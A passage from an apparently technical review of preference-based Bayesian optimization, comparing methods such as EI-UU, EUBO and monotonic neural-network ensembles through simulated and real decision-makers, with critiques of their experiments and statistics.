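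Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, reach a similar conclusion for Bradley-Terry answers and very general classes of bounded utility functions. Many earlier bounds included a factor $\kappa$, which is large when some options are much better than others. If utilities range from −5 to 5, $\kappa$ is about 22,000. The answer to a lopsided comparison is almost certain, so it reveals little about the size of the difference. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) had already removed $\kappa$ from the main term of the bound for utility functions described by a kernel. Its method works in rounds and, within each round, chooses comparisons by uncertainty alone, without using the answers.

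Ben Yahmed and colleagues instead choose both options together, favouring pairs with high estimated utilities and an uncertain difference. As the search closes in on the best option, it compares options of similar utility, where answers are most sensitive to small differences. For utilities that are linear in $d$ features of the design, their regret bound is of order

$$d\sqrt{T} + \kappa\, d^3,$$

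ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best possible rate, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that comparisons can be as statistically efficient as direct observations of utility.

The second term doesn't grow with $T$, apart from logarithmic factors, but it dominates when there are few questions. With five features and utilities between −5 and 5, it is about 2.8 million if the hidden constants are 1. Over 100 questions, regret can't exceed 1,000 even if every question compares the worst options, so the bound guarantees nothing for a search of that length.

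## Simulations: does learning preferences save trials?

In most tests of these methods, a program answers the questions in place of a patient, engineer or other real decision-maker. The program bases its answers on a utility function that researchers write down and hide from the optimizer.

### How a simulated decision-maker works

During the search, the program answers each question by computing the hidden utility of both outcomes and picking the better one, sometimes with deliberate mistakes. At the end, the researchers use the same function to calculate exactly how much the best design found is worth to the simulated person. They repeat the search many times, with new random starting designs and often a new hidden function, and average the scores.

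Suppose the optimizer in the running example knows all three outcomes but can offer only one option. In each run, the program draws a hidden $w$ between 0 and 1. Asking "A or B?" raises the average score from 0.55 to 0.75. Over 50 runs, that average has a standard error of 0.02, which is more than enough precision to detect a gain of 0.20.

In a simulation, researchers can test two methods on the same hidden function with the same number of trials, and measure which one reaches a higher utility or how many more trials the other needs to match it. A real patient can't repeat the search unaffected by the first attempt, and nobody knows the best utility she could have reached.

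The measured gain depends on how well the simulated person fits the optimizer's assumptions. Suppose a decision-maker judges an outcome only by its worse attribute, so her utility is $\min(y_1, y_2)$. A and B are both worth 0 to her, and C is worth 0.55. She picks at random when asked to choose between A and B. The optimizer, which assumes a weighted sum, then offers her that option instead of C. The question therefore lowers her utility by 0.55, although it gains 0.20 for the simulated people. A simulation that draws $w$ from the optimizer's own prior leaves out this loss because it never includes anyone like her.

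*Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank* (2022) warns that the choice of simulated decision-maker can bias such comparisons. Its simulated decision-maker judges a design by its worst weighted objective, with equal weights in one version and a single objective favoured in the other. In *ParetoChat* (2026), an AI agent plays the decision-maker, but a hidden utility function still scores the designs.

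### Five problems with error-free answers

Astudillo and Frazier tested EI-UU on three standard test functions and two more realistic problems:

| Problem | Adjustable settings | Attributes | What the hidden utility function rewards | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ1a | 6 | 2 | A weighted sum, as in the running example | 50 |
| DTLZ2 | 5 | 4 | Closeness to one of eight ideal outcomes | 50 |
| VLMOP3 | 2 | 3 | High attributes, with an unknown aversion to low ones | 50 |
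| Trading strategy | 3 | 2 | Average return, within an unknown limit on risk | 100 |
| Ambulance bases | 3 locations | 5 | Fast responses | 75 |

Each run began with a few random designs (14 for DTLZ1a). Before each later trial, the simulated decision-maker compared one random pair of observed outcomes, without error.

One competing method tried designs at random. Another was ParEGO, a popular method for mapping the Pareto front. Before each trial, ParEGO draws random weights for the attributes, combines them into one number, and applies expected improvement to that number. The changing weights spread the trials along the front. When trials are few, the mapped front is likely to miss the person's best design, as Ungredda, Branke and colleagues (2021) point out in *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*.

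Astudillo and Frazier also ran EI-UU and Thompson sampling without learning, so the belief about utility stayed at the prior throughout. EI-UU has two advantages over ParEGO: it gets the decision-maker's answers, and it starts with a prior that describes which utility functions are plausible. The versions without learning have only the prior, so comparing them with the full versions shows how much the answers help.

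EI-UU reached substantially higher utility than random search and ParEGO on all five problems. It also did better than the version of EI-UU that did not learn preferences on every problem except the ambulance problem, so the decision-maker's answers helped. Thompson sampling benefited from the answers on the same four problems, and it beat EI-UU on DTLZ2.

One random question per trial was therefore enough to improve the search, but the conditions were favourable. The program drew each hidden utility function from the optimizer's own starting prior. In DTLZ2, that prior contained only eight possibilities, so three error-free answers could identify the right one if each halved the list. Random questions narrow the list less efficiently, but a real person's ideal outcome could lie anywhere. The experiments also left out the point-estimate approach, so they show the value of learning preferences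 but not the value of tracking uncertainty about them.

### Why the answers didn't help with ambulances

In the ambulance problem, the optimizer chooses where to station three ambulances. The five attributes are the numbers of responses that take up to 5 minutes, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, 15 to 20, and more than 20. The hidden utility function is a weighted sum of the shares of responses in these intervals. The weights are unknown, but an interval of faster responses never has a lower weight than an interval of slower ones.

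Let $\theta_j$ be the weight on interval $j$, and let $S_j$ be the share of responses that take at most $5j$ minutes. The utility can then be rewritten as

$$U = \theta_5 + \sum_{j=1}^{4} (\theta_j - \theta_{j+1})\, S_j .$$

Because none of the differences between weights is negative, if one layout reaches at least as many people as another within 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes, every possible decision-maker likes it at least as much. The weights matter only when each layout reaches more people at a different time, for example one within 5 minutes and the other within 15. Astudillo and Frazier looked at the data and found a small region of layouts with high utility for a wide range of weights. Once the search reached that region, knowing the weights more precisely made little difference.

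EI-UU still beat ParEGO on this problem, but that lead can't have come from the answers. It probably came from the prior, which already favoured fast responses. ParEGO may also have had an unusually hard task. If the number of calls is fixed, moving a response into one interval takes it out of another. No layout then dominates any other when the goal is to maximize all five counts, so the Pareto front excludes nothing. Beating a method that maps the Pareto front is therefore weak evidence that asking questions helps, unless a version without learning does worse.

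### More attributes and wrong answers

Lin and colleagues ran a harder test with four outcome functions, including vehicle crash safety and car cab design. Each had three to nine attributes and was paired with two hidden utility functions, some of which had diminishing returns. In one vehicle-safety version, the third attribute adds 8 units of utility per unit up to a threshold of 0.8, and only 2 per unit beyond it. The optimizer modelled utility with a Gaussian process and had to learn such shapes from a simulated decision-maker's answers. The decision-maker answered wrongly 10% of the time, a rate based on pilot sessions with real users.

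In the main experiment, the optimizer first tried 16 or 32 designs. It then went through three rounds, each with 25 questions followed by a batch of trials. This makes 75 questions in total, with 40 trials for vehicle safety and 80 for the car cab. EUBO chose the questions, and the batch version of EI-UU chose the trials. Lin and colleagues ran each search 30 times and compared four alternatives:

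- **Known utility.** The optimizer knows the hidden function from the start, which gives an approximate upper limit on what any method could achieve.
- **Preferential Bayesian optimization.** The decision-maker compares only designs that the optimizer has already tried.
- **Front mapping.** A version of ParEGO for noisy batches of trials asks no questions.
- **Spread-out designs.** The optimizer covers the range of designs evenly and ignores all results.

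EUBO consistently did better than every method except the one given the known utility. Preferential Bayesian optimization did worse than EUBO, even with the same number of questions. Front mapping also did worse, which is unsurprising with so many attributes, because 80 designs spread evenly over an eight-dimensional front give fewer than two points along each dimension.

The choice of questions also affected the results. In a separate experiment with 100 runs, the optimizer ran one batch of trials, asked its questions, and then named the design it expected to be best. EUBO did at least as well as the alternatives when it chose from outcomes that seemed achievable based on the trials, and BALD did slightly worse. EUBO did badly when it could also choose outcomes that no design could produce. When limited to outcomes that seemed achievable, its lead was largest on a problem with six constraints,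 where most outcomes violated at least one and had a utility near zero. Comparing two such outcomes may reveal something about the utility function, but it does little to locate the best design.

A constant error rate ignores how close the options are, a simplification that *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) criticizes. To account for this closeness, Lin and colleagues repeated the main experiment with probit noise, set to give 10% errors on average among the best tenth of designs. Error rates in the questions asked ranged from 3% to 20% across problems and methods. The highest rate occurred with a version of EUBO, probably because it tends to compare good options that are close in utility. Even so, EUBO matched or beat every alternative that had to learn the utility function.

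These simulated people fit the optimizer's model less neatly than Astudillo and Frazier's did, because their utility functions didn't come from its prior. But each still had one fixed utility function and never got tired. They got one comparison in ten wrong, yet at the end they picked the best of up to 80 tried designs without error. Assuming an error-free final pick probably helps front mapping most, because that method uses the person's preferences only in that pick.

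### One round of questions or three

To reduce interruptions, Lin and colleagues also tried asking all 75 questions after the first batch of trials, then running the remaining three batches without further input. For EUBO, the final utility did not differ significantly from that with three rounds of questions. With only 30 runs, a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely.

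One session is enough for EUBO because it learns preferences over outcomes, which still apply when the designs are new. In the running example, an optimizer that has learned $w$ can value any later outcome without another comparison from the decision-maker.

Preferential Bayesian optimization did much worse with one round of questions than with three. Its model links designs directly to utility, so a new trial adds nothing to the model until the decision-maker compares the new design with another. If all the questions come after the first batch, the optimizer chooses every later batch using the same model of utility. The method's progress largely stopped after the second batch.

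Lin and colleagues used the same batch size in both schedules to make the comparison fair. A single session has a further advantage that they didn't test, because once the person has gone, the optimizer can run the trials one at a time and learn from each before choosing the next.

### Asking during the search or after it

Another schedule is to map the Pareto front first and then ask the person questions to find their favourite point on it. Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025) compared this with asking during the search in *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization*. They assumed that outcomes take little computation, so their experiments measure how many questions are needed, not how many trials.

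Both schedules began with 12 to 30 random comparisons, depending on the problem, and then used EUBO to choose 50 more. The score was the simple regret of one recommended design. Asking during the search gave lower regret on the three problems with six or nine attributes, but mapping the front first worked better with three attributes.

To map the front for three attributes, an evolutionary algorithm kept a population of 200 designs for 500 generations, or roughly 100,000 evaluations. For the larger problems, it kept 1,500 designs for 2,500 generations, or about 3.75 million evaluations. Spreading 200 designs over a two-dimensional front gives about 14 per direction, but spreading 1,500 over the five-dimensional front of the six-attribute problem gives only about four. On that problem, mapping first led to faster progress at the start because every question compared good designs, but progress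 then stalled because the mapped front was too coarse, even after millions of evaluations. Asking during the search let the optimizer keep refining the designs the person seemed to like. An optimizer with only 80 expensive trials would have a far coarser front to start from.

Huber and colleagues also tested whether to model utility as a function of the outcome or of the design. This comparison is cleaner than Lin and colleagues' test against preferential Bayesian optimization because both versions used the same rule for choosing questions. Modelling outcomes generally worked better, probably because outcomes usually had fewer attributes than designs had settings. Only the car cab problem had more attributes than settings (nine versus seven), and the difference there was modest.

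Regret still fell when the simulated person misjudged 15% or 30% of comparisons among the best 1% of designs, but it fell more slowly. Offering a menu of 4 or 16 designs instead of one generally reduced regret, particularly after few questions or with noisy answers, although each extra design helped less than the one before.

Adding 64 artificial comparisons, in which one outcome beat another on every attribute, nudged the Gaussian process towards assigning higher utility to more of each attribute and improved results modestly. Without such guidance, a search can recommend a treatment that is slightly worse in every respect than a similar one. *User-Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality* (Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a general weakness of searches guided by a learned utility function, and adds a local gradient search to its own method. Front mapping discards a dominated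 design as soon as it finds a better one.

### One rule for learning and searching

*Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) uses one score throughout, instead of alternating between rounds of questions and batches of trials. In each round the optimizer tries two designs, and the simulated decision-maker compares their outcomes without error. The score for a pair is the sum of how good the better design is likely to be, how much the trials would reveal about $f$, and how much the comparison would reveal about $U$.

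Li and colleagues tested this on a power grid with ten settings and four attributes: cost, even voltage, service to priority sites, and resilience. They compared it with four ways of combining EUBO with expected improvement, based on Lin and colleagues' framework. The table shows the utility of the best design found, at the end and averaged over the whole search.

| Method | Final | Average over the search |
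|---|---|---|
| *Pragmatic Curiosity* | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| EUBO throughout | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| EUBO, then expected improvement | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Expected improvement, then EUBO | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Expected improvement, with occasional EUBO questions | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Random designs | 5.1 | 4.6 |

The final lead over EUBO is only 0.1, which equals EUBO's standard error, and EUBO found good designs sooner. The best-performing version of EUBO also used one rule throughout, so the results suggest that switching between rules worsens performance, but they don't show that the new score is better than EUBO.

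A second experiment removed parts of the score. On the power grid, with results on a different scale, an optimizer that pursued only high expected utility finished at −1.95, below random designs at −1.25. Adding a term for information about $U$ raised this to 5.92, and adding one for information about $f$ as well gave 5.86. All these versions learned from the answers, so the difference came from choosing pairs whose answers would be informative. But on a vehicle-safety problem the information terms made no detectable difference, and on penicillin production even the full score didn't significantly beat random designs.

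The statistics for the power grid are odd. Averaged over the search, the full score led random designs by 3.5 (95% interval 3.0 to 4.1), yet the corrected p-value was 0.25. That is the smallest value this test can give with five paired runs, and 20 runs with such a consistent lead would give a far smaller one. The analysis may therefore have used fewer than the 20 runs that Li and colleagues report.

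### Answers in place of trials

Comparisons can also save trials when the person's preferences are already known. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* simulates an expert who guesses which of two untried designs would turn out better. The answers are evidence about $f$, not $U$. The optimizer chooses between questions and trials using Ungredda and Branke's rule of expected gain per unit of cost.

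Each search in the main experiments had a budget of 150 units, with each trial using 5 and each question using 1. The optimizer used nearly all its early budget on questions, then moved to trials as the answers began to add little information. With linear utility functions, it did at least as well as every method that used only trials or only questions.

Further runs on a test function with six settings varied the cost ratio. The numbers of questions and trials below are calculated from the average share of the budget spent on each.

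| Cost of a trial relative to a question | Budget spent on questions | Questions | Trials | Trials if it asked nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | about 5 | about 145 | 150 |
| 2 | 13% | about 20 | about 65 | 75 |
| 5 | 30% | about 45 | about 21 | 30 |
| 10 | 36% | about 54 | about 10 | 15 |
| 20 | 41% | about 62 | about 4 | 7 |

When a trial cost five times as much as a question, about 45 questions replaced nine trials. When a question cost twice as much as a trial, the optimizer asked none. It also asked fewer questions when the expert's answers were noisier. In the first quarter of the search, questions took up 95% of spending at the lowest noise level and 31% at the highest.

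The simulated expert's guesses follow the true outcome function apart from random errors, which tend to cancel out over many answers. A real expert may misunderstand how designs produce outcomes and so make the same error every time. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* acknowledges that its model would treat such errors as random noise. Repeated answers could then make the optimizer more confident in the expert's mistake, which would take extra trials to correct.

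## Simulations: does keeping the uncertainty beat a single estimate?

Astudillo and Frazier did not compare their methods with the point-estimate approach, so their experiments measured the value of the decision-maker's answers but not the value of keeping the uncertainty. To measure the latter, a simulation would have to give the same answers to two optimizers, one using the full distribution over possible preferences and the other using a single estimate.

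The running example shows how different these two quantities can be. Suppose the optimizer knows all three outcomes and asks "A or B?", with a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer. It then has two trials to build a menu. If the answer is "A", the mean of $w$ is 0.70.

| Optimizer | Designs it tries after the answer "A" | Average utility of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| EI-UU, ignoring the answer | C, then A or B | 0.651 |
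| Expected improvement with $w = 0.70$ | A, then B or C | 0.741 |
| EI-UU with the updated belief | A, then B | 0.750 |

Under the single estimate, neither B nor C can improve on A, so both score zero and the table assumes a coin flip between them. Using the answer adds 0.090, and keeping the uncertainty adds another 0.009. Without the middle row, a reader could easily, but mistakenly, credit the whole difference to keeping the uncertainty.

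### The nearest direct test

Wang, Branke and Poloczek came closest to making the missing comparison in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*. They represent the belief about utility with an ensemble of eight small neural networks. The networks train on the same answers but start from different random weights, so their predictions can differ on trade-offs that the answers don't settle. To choose a trial, the optimizer computes EI-UU by averaging over the eight networks and over random draws of the outcome.

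Each network takes an outcome and returns a utility. An exponential function keeps all the connection weights positive, so increasing any attribute never lowers the utility (monotonicity).

The networks learn by minimizing the *hinge loss*. If the decision-maker preferred $y$ to $y'$, the loss for that comparison is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - \alpha\,[g(y) - g(y')]\big),$$

where $g$ is the network's utility function and $\alpha$ is a positive number that training also adjusts. With $\alpha = 1$, a network that places the winner 0.4 above the loser has a loss of 0.6. If it places the winner 0.4 below, the loss is 1.4. Once the winner is at least 1 above, the loss is zero. Unlike the probit and logistic likelihoods, the hinge loss does not give the probability of an answer. The spread of the eight networks is therefore only a rough substitute for a belief computed by Bayes' rule.

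Wang and colleagues put all eight networks on a common scale so that none dominates the average. They shift each network's utilities by subtracting the highest one among the outcomes compared so far, then divide by a measure of how much the network's utilities vary over those outcomes. Each network's top-rated outcome then has a utility of zero, whichever outcome that is. This method doesn't require anyone to name a best and a worst outcome in advance, but the scale can shift as the decision-maker compares new outcomes.

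They tested the method on six problems:

| Problem | Adjustable settings | Attributes | Hidden utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2 | 3 | 2 | Weighted sum |
| VLMOP3 | 2 | 3 | Diminishing returns on each attribute |
| ZDT1 | 10 | 2 | Sum plus an exponential term |
| OSY | 6 | 8 | Sum of squares |
| Vehicle safety | 5 | 3 | Product of rising curves, one per attribute |
| Car cab | 7 | 9 | Product of the attributes, each plus a constant |

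Each search began with 16 or 32 designs and 10 or 20 comparisons. The optimizer then alternated between one trial and one question about outcomes it had already observed. The noise in the utility difference had a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 20 repetitions, the ensemble had the lowest simple regret among the methods that had to learn the utility function, except on DTLZ2, where the hidden utility is a weighted sum and a weighted-sum model did slightly better.

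Wang and colleagues then ran an ablation, repeating the experiment with a single network in place of the eight. The optimizer did consistently worse.

### Why the ablation leaves the question open

We would expect that result if keeping the uncertainty helps, but an ensemble also reduces overfitting. Each network has more than a thousand weights and only a few dozen answers to learn from, so much of what it predicts depends on its random starting point. Averaging the networks' predictions removes some of this randomness. If the networks' errors on an outcome are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging eight networks reduces the standard deviation to about 0.07. An optimizer would get this benefit even if it treated the average as certain. Wang and colleagues credit the ensemble's advantage to both the range of preferences it covers and the reduced overfitting.

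Using one randomly initialized network is also a weak version of the point-estimate approach. Wang and colleagues liken it to estimating EI-UU from a single random sample, so it is closer to Thompson sampling than to optimizing a best estimate. A fairer baseline would average the eight rescaled networks into one utility function.

The ablation may also have worsened the questions. Wang and colleagues choose questions with a variant of EUBO that depends on the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. With one network, the variance is zero and the score is the higher of the two predicted utilities, so every pair that includes the top-rated outcome ties for the highest score. If the single-network optimizer kept this rule, it learned from poorly chosen questions and also ignored uncertainty in its trials. Poor questions can make results much worse, as they did in Li and colleagues' power-grid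 experiment.

### Averaging over preferences without the control

Ozaki and colleagues also average expected improvement over both unknowns, in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*. They assume the Chebyshev utility function

$$U(y) = \min_\ell \; \frac{y_\ell}{w_\ell},$$

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. The attribute that is lowest relative to its weight determines the utility. In the running example, with equal weights, C is worth 1.1 and A and B are worth nothing. For any point on the Pareto front, some choice of weights makes it the best, which is not true of a weighted sum.

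The simulated decision-maker answers comparisons and also makes "improvement requests", in which she looks at one outcome and names the attribute she would most like to improve. The optimizer treats her answer as evidence that her utility rises fastest when that attribute improves. For C, she would name the first attribute if its weight were above 0.5, so the optimizer learns which of the two attributes matters more to her. With ten attributes, a request can carry up to 3.3 bits of information, versus one bit for a comparison.

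The most useful comparison in the experiments was with an optimizer that knew the true weights from the start. Over 10 runs per problem, the optimizer that had to learn the weights did about as well on seven benchmark functions and on tuning a three-class classifier. The attributes in the tuning problem were the fractions of each class that the classifier labeled correctly. Knowing the weights gave better results only on CIFAR-10, an image-recognition task with ten classes and so ten attributes.

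If learning the weights works as well as knowing them, the remaining uncertainty barely hurts performance, and a good single estimate would probably have done well too. So most of these problems could not have shown an advantage from keeping the whole belief, though CIFAR-10 might have. In a separate test of preference learning, the average distance between the true weights and weights sampled from the belief fell to about 0.1 within a few tens of rounds, even with ten attributes. Ozaki and colleagues consider this small enough to speed up the search. But for ten weights that add up to 1, a distance of 0.1 means a typical error of 0.03 per weight, about a third of the average weight. For comparison, two random draws from the distribution that generated the true weights are typically about 0.29 apart.

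The method also beat EI-UU, but this is little evidence about the value of keeping the uncertainty, because EI-UU averages over the belief in essentially the same way. The advantage may come from better questions, since Ozaki and colleagues choose theirs with BALD, while the original EI-UU experiments used random pairs. In the extended version of the paper, they repeated the comparison without improvement requests. Their method still won, although on one function EI-UU had lower regret until about round 25. They also varied the types of question and the number of random samples in the average, from 10 to 5,000. Using fewer samples slowed the search somewhat, but not drastically. None of these tests replaced the belief with a single estimate.

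*Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* combines the two approaches. Its optimizer uses the whole belief to choose questions, but only the average weights for each archetype, or typical pattern of preferences, to choose trials. This saves computation because the optimizer doesn't have to average over random preferences and random outcomes at once. The method outperformed earlier preference-based methods on synthetic benchmarks and a chemical process. This suggests an optimizer can do well without using the whole belief to choose trials, but the method also models the decision-maker differently from the earlier ones, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

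Combining the archetypes into one function can also make the optimizer miss useful designs. Suppose the decision-maker in the running example has $w = 0.9$ on half of all occasions and $w = 0.1$ on the others. With a weighted sum, the combined function equals the one for $w = 0.5$, so the optimizer tries C, and neither A nor B then counts as an improvement. C is the right choice if she needs one design for all occasions, but if she can choose from the menu each time, A and B together would give her 0.9 instead of 0.55.

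*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization via Adaptive ε-Constraints Decomposition* (2026) cleanly tests whether keeping uncertainty about outcomes improves results. Its optimizer uses one random draw from its Gaussian process to help map the Pareto front. Replacing the draw with the process's mean gave worse results in most cases, although it did slightly better on a water-planning problem by one of three measures. The paper's explanation is that the mean is too greedy and leaves too little variety for exploration.

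Uncertainty about preferences may behave differently from uncertainty about $f$. Trying an uncertain design gives information about $f$ at that design, but the trial alone gives none about $U$. Any benefit from keeping the uncertainty about $U$ has to come from a better menu or from later questions about the new outcome.

### When the belief itself is wrong

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the weighted-sum model kept a distribution over the weights. It still did worse than the ensemble on all five problems where the utility function was not a weighted sum and no set of weights was right.

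Ozaki and colleagues tested their own assumption in a similar way. They generated true utilities by summing S-shaped curves, which the Chebyshev function cannot reproduce, and compared the Chebyshev model with a Gaussian process that favours monotonic functions. On two test functions, with comparisons only, the Chebyshev model did no better than the more flexible Gaussian process, which they had expected to need more answers.

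#### Ignored monotonicity

A standard Gaussian process doesn't assume monotonicity. When Wang and colleagues removed this assumption from their ensemble, the results got worse. One two-attribute utility function in the paper has two peaks along a line where one attribute rises as the other falls. The ensemble showed this pattern after 15 comparisons, while the Gaussian process needed 30.

Moss and colleagues used the same six problems to test their modified Gaussian process, in which a penalty on decreases steers random draws towards monotonic functions. With this change, the Gaussian process often matched the ensemble, so monotonicity probably explains a large part of the ensemble's original advantage. It can't explain all of it, because the ensemble beat the unmodified Gaussian process even without monotonicity. The two studies also differ in method, since Moss and colleagues used ordinary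 EUBO to choose questions and selected each trial from a list of candidate designs instead of climbing the gradient of the score.

Monotonicity is itself an assumption, and it would be wrong for a drug whose concentration should stay near a target.

#### Noisy answers

Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments with noise of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 in the utility difference. The ensemble beat the Gaussian process at all three levels. The highest level was severe for vehicle safety, where utilities span only about 0.6. If two designs differ by 0.1, the decision-maker picks the worse one 16% of the time at a noise level of 0.1 and 42% at 0.5. Even between the best and worst designs, she would choose wrongly about 12% of the time at the highest level. The Gaussian process deteriorated substantially there, while the ensemble remained reasonably effective. Wang and colleagues attribute this to monotonicity,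 which still rules out many wrong utility functions when the answers are nearly random.

The ensemble generally received more wrong answers than the Gaussian process did, yet it found better designs. This is probably because it compared good designs with similar utilities, where mistakes are common but lose little utility.

These experiments changed the noise in the answers, but an optimizer can also assume the wrong noise level, which would make its belief too narrow or too wide. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) varied the assumed noise scale from a quarter of its default to four times the default. Performance stayed similar on all seven benchmark functions, possibly because a model that can adjust the scale of its utilities can compensate for a wrong noise level.

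#### Poor approximations

In one small test, a single estimate was more accurate than samples from the belief. Wang and colleagues used a true utility of $y_1 + 2y_2$, error-free answers, and a model with two unknown weights. Only the ratio of the weights affects the answers. After 20 comparisons, the best-fitting weights had about the correct ratio, 1 to 2. When the researchers sampled from the belief with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, the average weights also had the right ratio, but individual samples often did not. The correlation between the two weights across samples should have been close to 1, but it was 0.75 after 20 comparisons, 0.85 after 40, and 0.95 after about 100.

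An optimizer that averaged over these samples would use trials on trade-offs that the answers had already made very unlikely, whereas a point estimate would have been almost exactly right. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the prior, which treated the weights as independent although only their ratio matters. The likelihood probably contributed too, because it allowed for errors in the answers and so didn't rule out the ratios that contradicted them. Requiring the weights to add up to 1, as in the running example, would leave only the trade-off to learn.

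With a neural network, the problem was much worse. After 100 comparisons on a function with one input, the fit was still poor, and the distribution of the last layer's weights was almost the same as the prior. The fit was good after 2,000 comparisons, but that is far more than a patient could answer. Wang and colleagues therefore chose an ensemble over sampling.

Even with the ensemble, the variant of EUBO that treats the networks' predictions for two outcomes as independent beat ordinary EUBO on most problems when answers were noisy. In theory it should do worse, because predictions for similar outcomes are usually correlated, and ignoring this correlation overrates comparisons between them. The variant lost its advantage when answers were error-free. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks learned false correlations from wrong answers.

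### Measuring the quality of the uncertainty

Wang and colleagues also checked each model's predictions on random pairs of outcomes. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to the option the decision-maker preferred, and how often it predicted her preference correctly.

| Problem | Gaussian process: probability | Gaussian process: correct | Ensemble: probability | Ensemble: correct |
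|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2 | 0.622 | 90% | 0.924 | 92% |
| VLMOP3 | 0.625 | 86% | 0.915 | 92% |
| ZDT1 | 0.674 | 92% | 0.951 | 96% |
| Vehicle safety | 0.630 | 82% | 0.863 | 86% |
| OSY | 0.640 | 82% | 0.878 | 88% |
| Car cab | 0.658 | 84% | 0.951 | 96% |

The Gaussian process usually predicted choices correctly, but with probabilities that were far too low. On DTLZ2, it predicted 90% of the choices correctly while giving them an average probability of only 0.62. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the arbitrary scale of utility. If a model's utilities are small relative to its assumed noise, every predicted choice gets a probability close to 0.5. An optimizer using such a model may keep running trials for preferences that the decision-maker's answers have nearly ruled out.

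They conclude that the ensemble has the best uncertainty, but their measure rewards overconfidence. If a model predicts 90% of choices correctly and gives each prediction a probability of 0.9, it is well calibrated, and its average score is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. If it gives each prediction a probability of 1 instead, its score rises to 0.90. On all six problems, the ensemble's score is within 0.01 of its share of correct predictions, and a model that was always certain would score exactly that share. The ensemble could still be well calibrated if it were certain about most pairs and entirely unsure about the rest, but the table doesn't show whether it is well calibrated or overconfident. A logarithmic score would be a better test because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

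The differences in accuracy are also uncertain. The test appears to have used 50 pairs per problem, which gives each percentage a standard error of about 4 points. Most of the gaps between the two models are 2 to 6 points.

### Computing time

On a laptop processor, fitting the utility model once took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for the Gaussian process and 3.5 to 5.6 seconds for the ensemble. Wang and colleagues also tried a single monotonic network with a probability distribution over every weight, fitted by variational inference. This network represents uncertainty more elaborately than the ensemble does, but it took 61 to 124 seconds to fit and generally led to worse designs.

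If the eight networks train one after another, a single network should take about an eighth of the ensemble's time, or 0.4 to 0.7 seconds. Keeping all eight would then add at most about eight minutes over 100 rounds, which is negligible if each simulator run takes hours. The delay matters more when trials are quick, as in Lee and colleagues' network tuning, or when a person is waiting for the next question and might tolerate five seconds but not two minutes.

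The search for the next design adds to these times, because the optimizer has to average over preferences for every design it considers. For the Chebyshev utility function, Ozaki and colleagues found a way to avoid some of the sampling. Under fixed weights, a design has a utility of at least $u$ exactly when every attribute $\ell$ is at least $w_\ell u$. If the attributes are independent with means $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviations $\sigma_\ell$, expected improvement is

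$$\int_{u^*}^{\infty} \prod_\ell \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_\ell - w_\ell u}{\sigma_\ell}\right) du,$$

where $u^*$ is the utility of the best design tried so far. This is an integral over one variable however many attributes there are, so the optimizer only needs random samples of the weights.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A clean test would keep the model of outcomes, the model of utility and the starting designs the same, and change only how the optimizer uses the belief to choose trials. It would compare at least four versions:

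- EI-UU, averaged over the whole belief.
- Expected improvement under the average utility function.
- Expected improvement under the most probable utility function.
- Expected improvement under one utility function drawn afresh from the belief before each trial.

With Wang and colleagues' ensemble, the average utility function would be the mean of the eight rescaled networks, so it would benefit from reduced overfitting as much as EI-UU does.

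All four versions should receive the same answers to the same questions. The simplest way to do this is to ask every question about a fixed set of outcomes before the trials begin. A second experiment could let each version choose its own questions, to test whether keeping the uncertainty helps more in choosing questions than in choosing trials.

The test should also score each search twice, once by the best design on the menu and once by the single design the optimizer would recommend. If the belief is accurate, theory predicts that EI-UU will tie with the average utility function on the single recommendation and beat it on the menu, mostly when answers are few or noisy. Some of the hidden utility functions should lie outside the model, since a wrong belief could reverse these results.

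The number of runs matters because the effect may be small. In the running example at the start of this section, keeping the uncertainty adds 0.009 to the average utility of the menu. If both optimizers are tested with the same decision-makers and answers, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.055 per run. With 20 runs, the standard error would be 0.012, which is larger than the gain. The gain would be twice its standard error only with about 150 runs.

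## Studies with real decision-makers

Nobody knows the best utility a real person could have reached, so studies with people must rely on indirect measures, such as response time and whether participants like the result.

### The pilots at Meta

Lin and colleagues used five pilot studies at Meta to set the error rate for their simulations and to estimate how many questions people would tolerate. The participants were data scientists and machine-learning engineers who routinely used Bayesian optimization to tune how a recommender system ranks content. They compared pairs of outcomes with four to nine attributes each.

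| Pilot, fastest first | Mean time per comparison (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) | Attributes | Adjustable settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 10.7 | 5.7 | 9 | 11 |
| 4 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 6 | 8 |

At these speeds, the 75 questions in the main simulations would take 10 to 16 minutes. More attributes did not clearly slow people down. The fastest pilot had nine attributes, and the two pilots with six attributes differed by almost 4 seconds per question. In the fastest pilot, people answered a question containing 18 numbers in 7.8 seconds, so they probably looked at only a few. They were also professionals judging the kind of results they worked with, so a patient weighing unfamiliar side effects would probably need longer.

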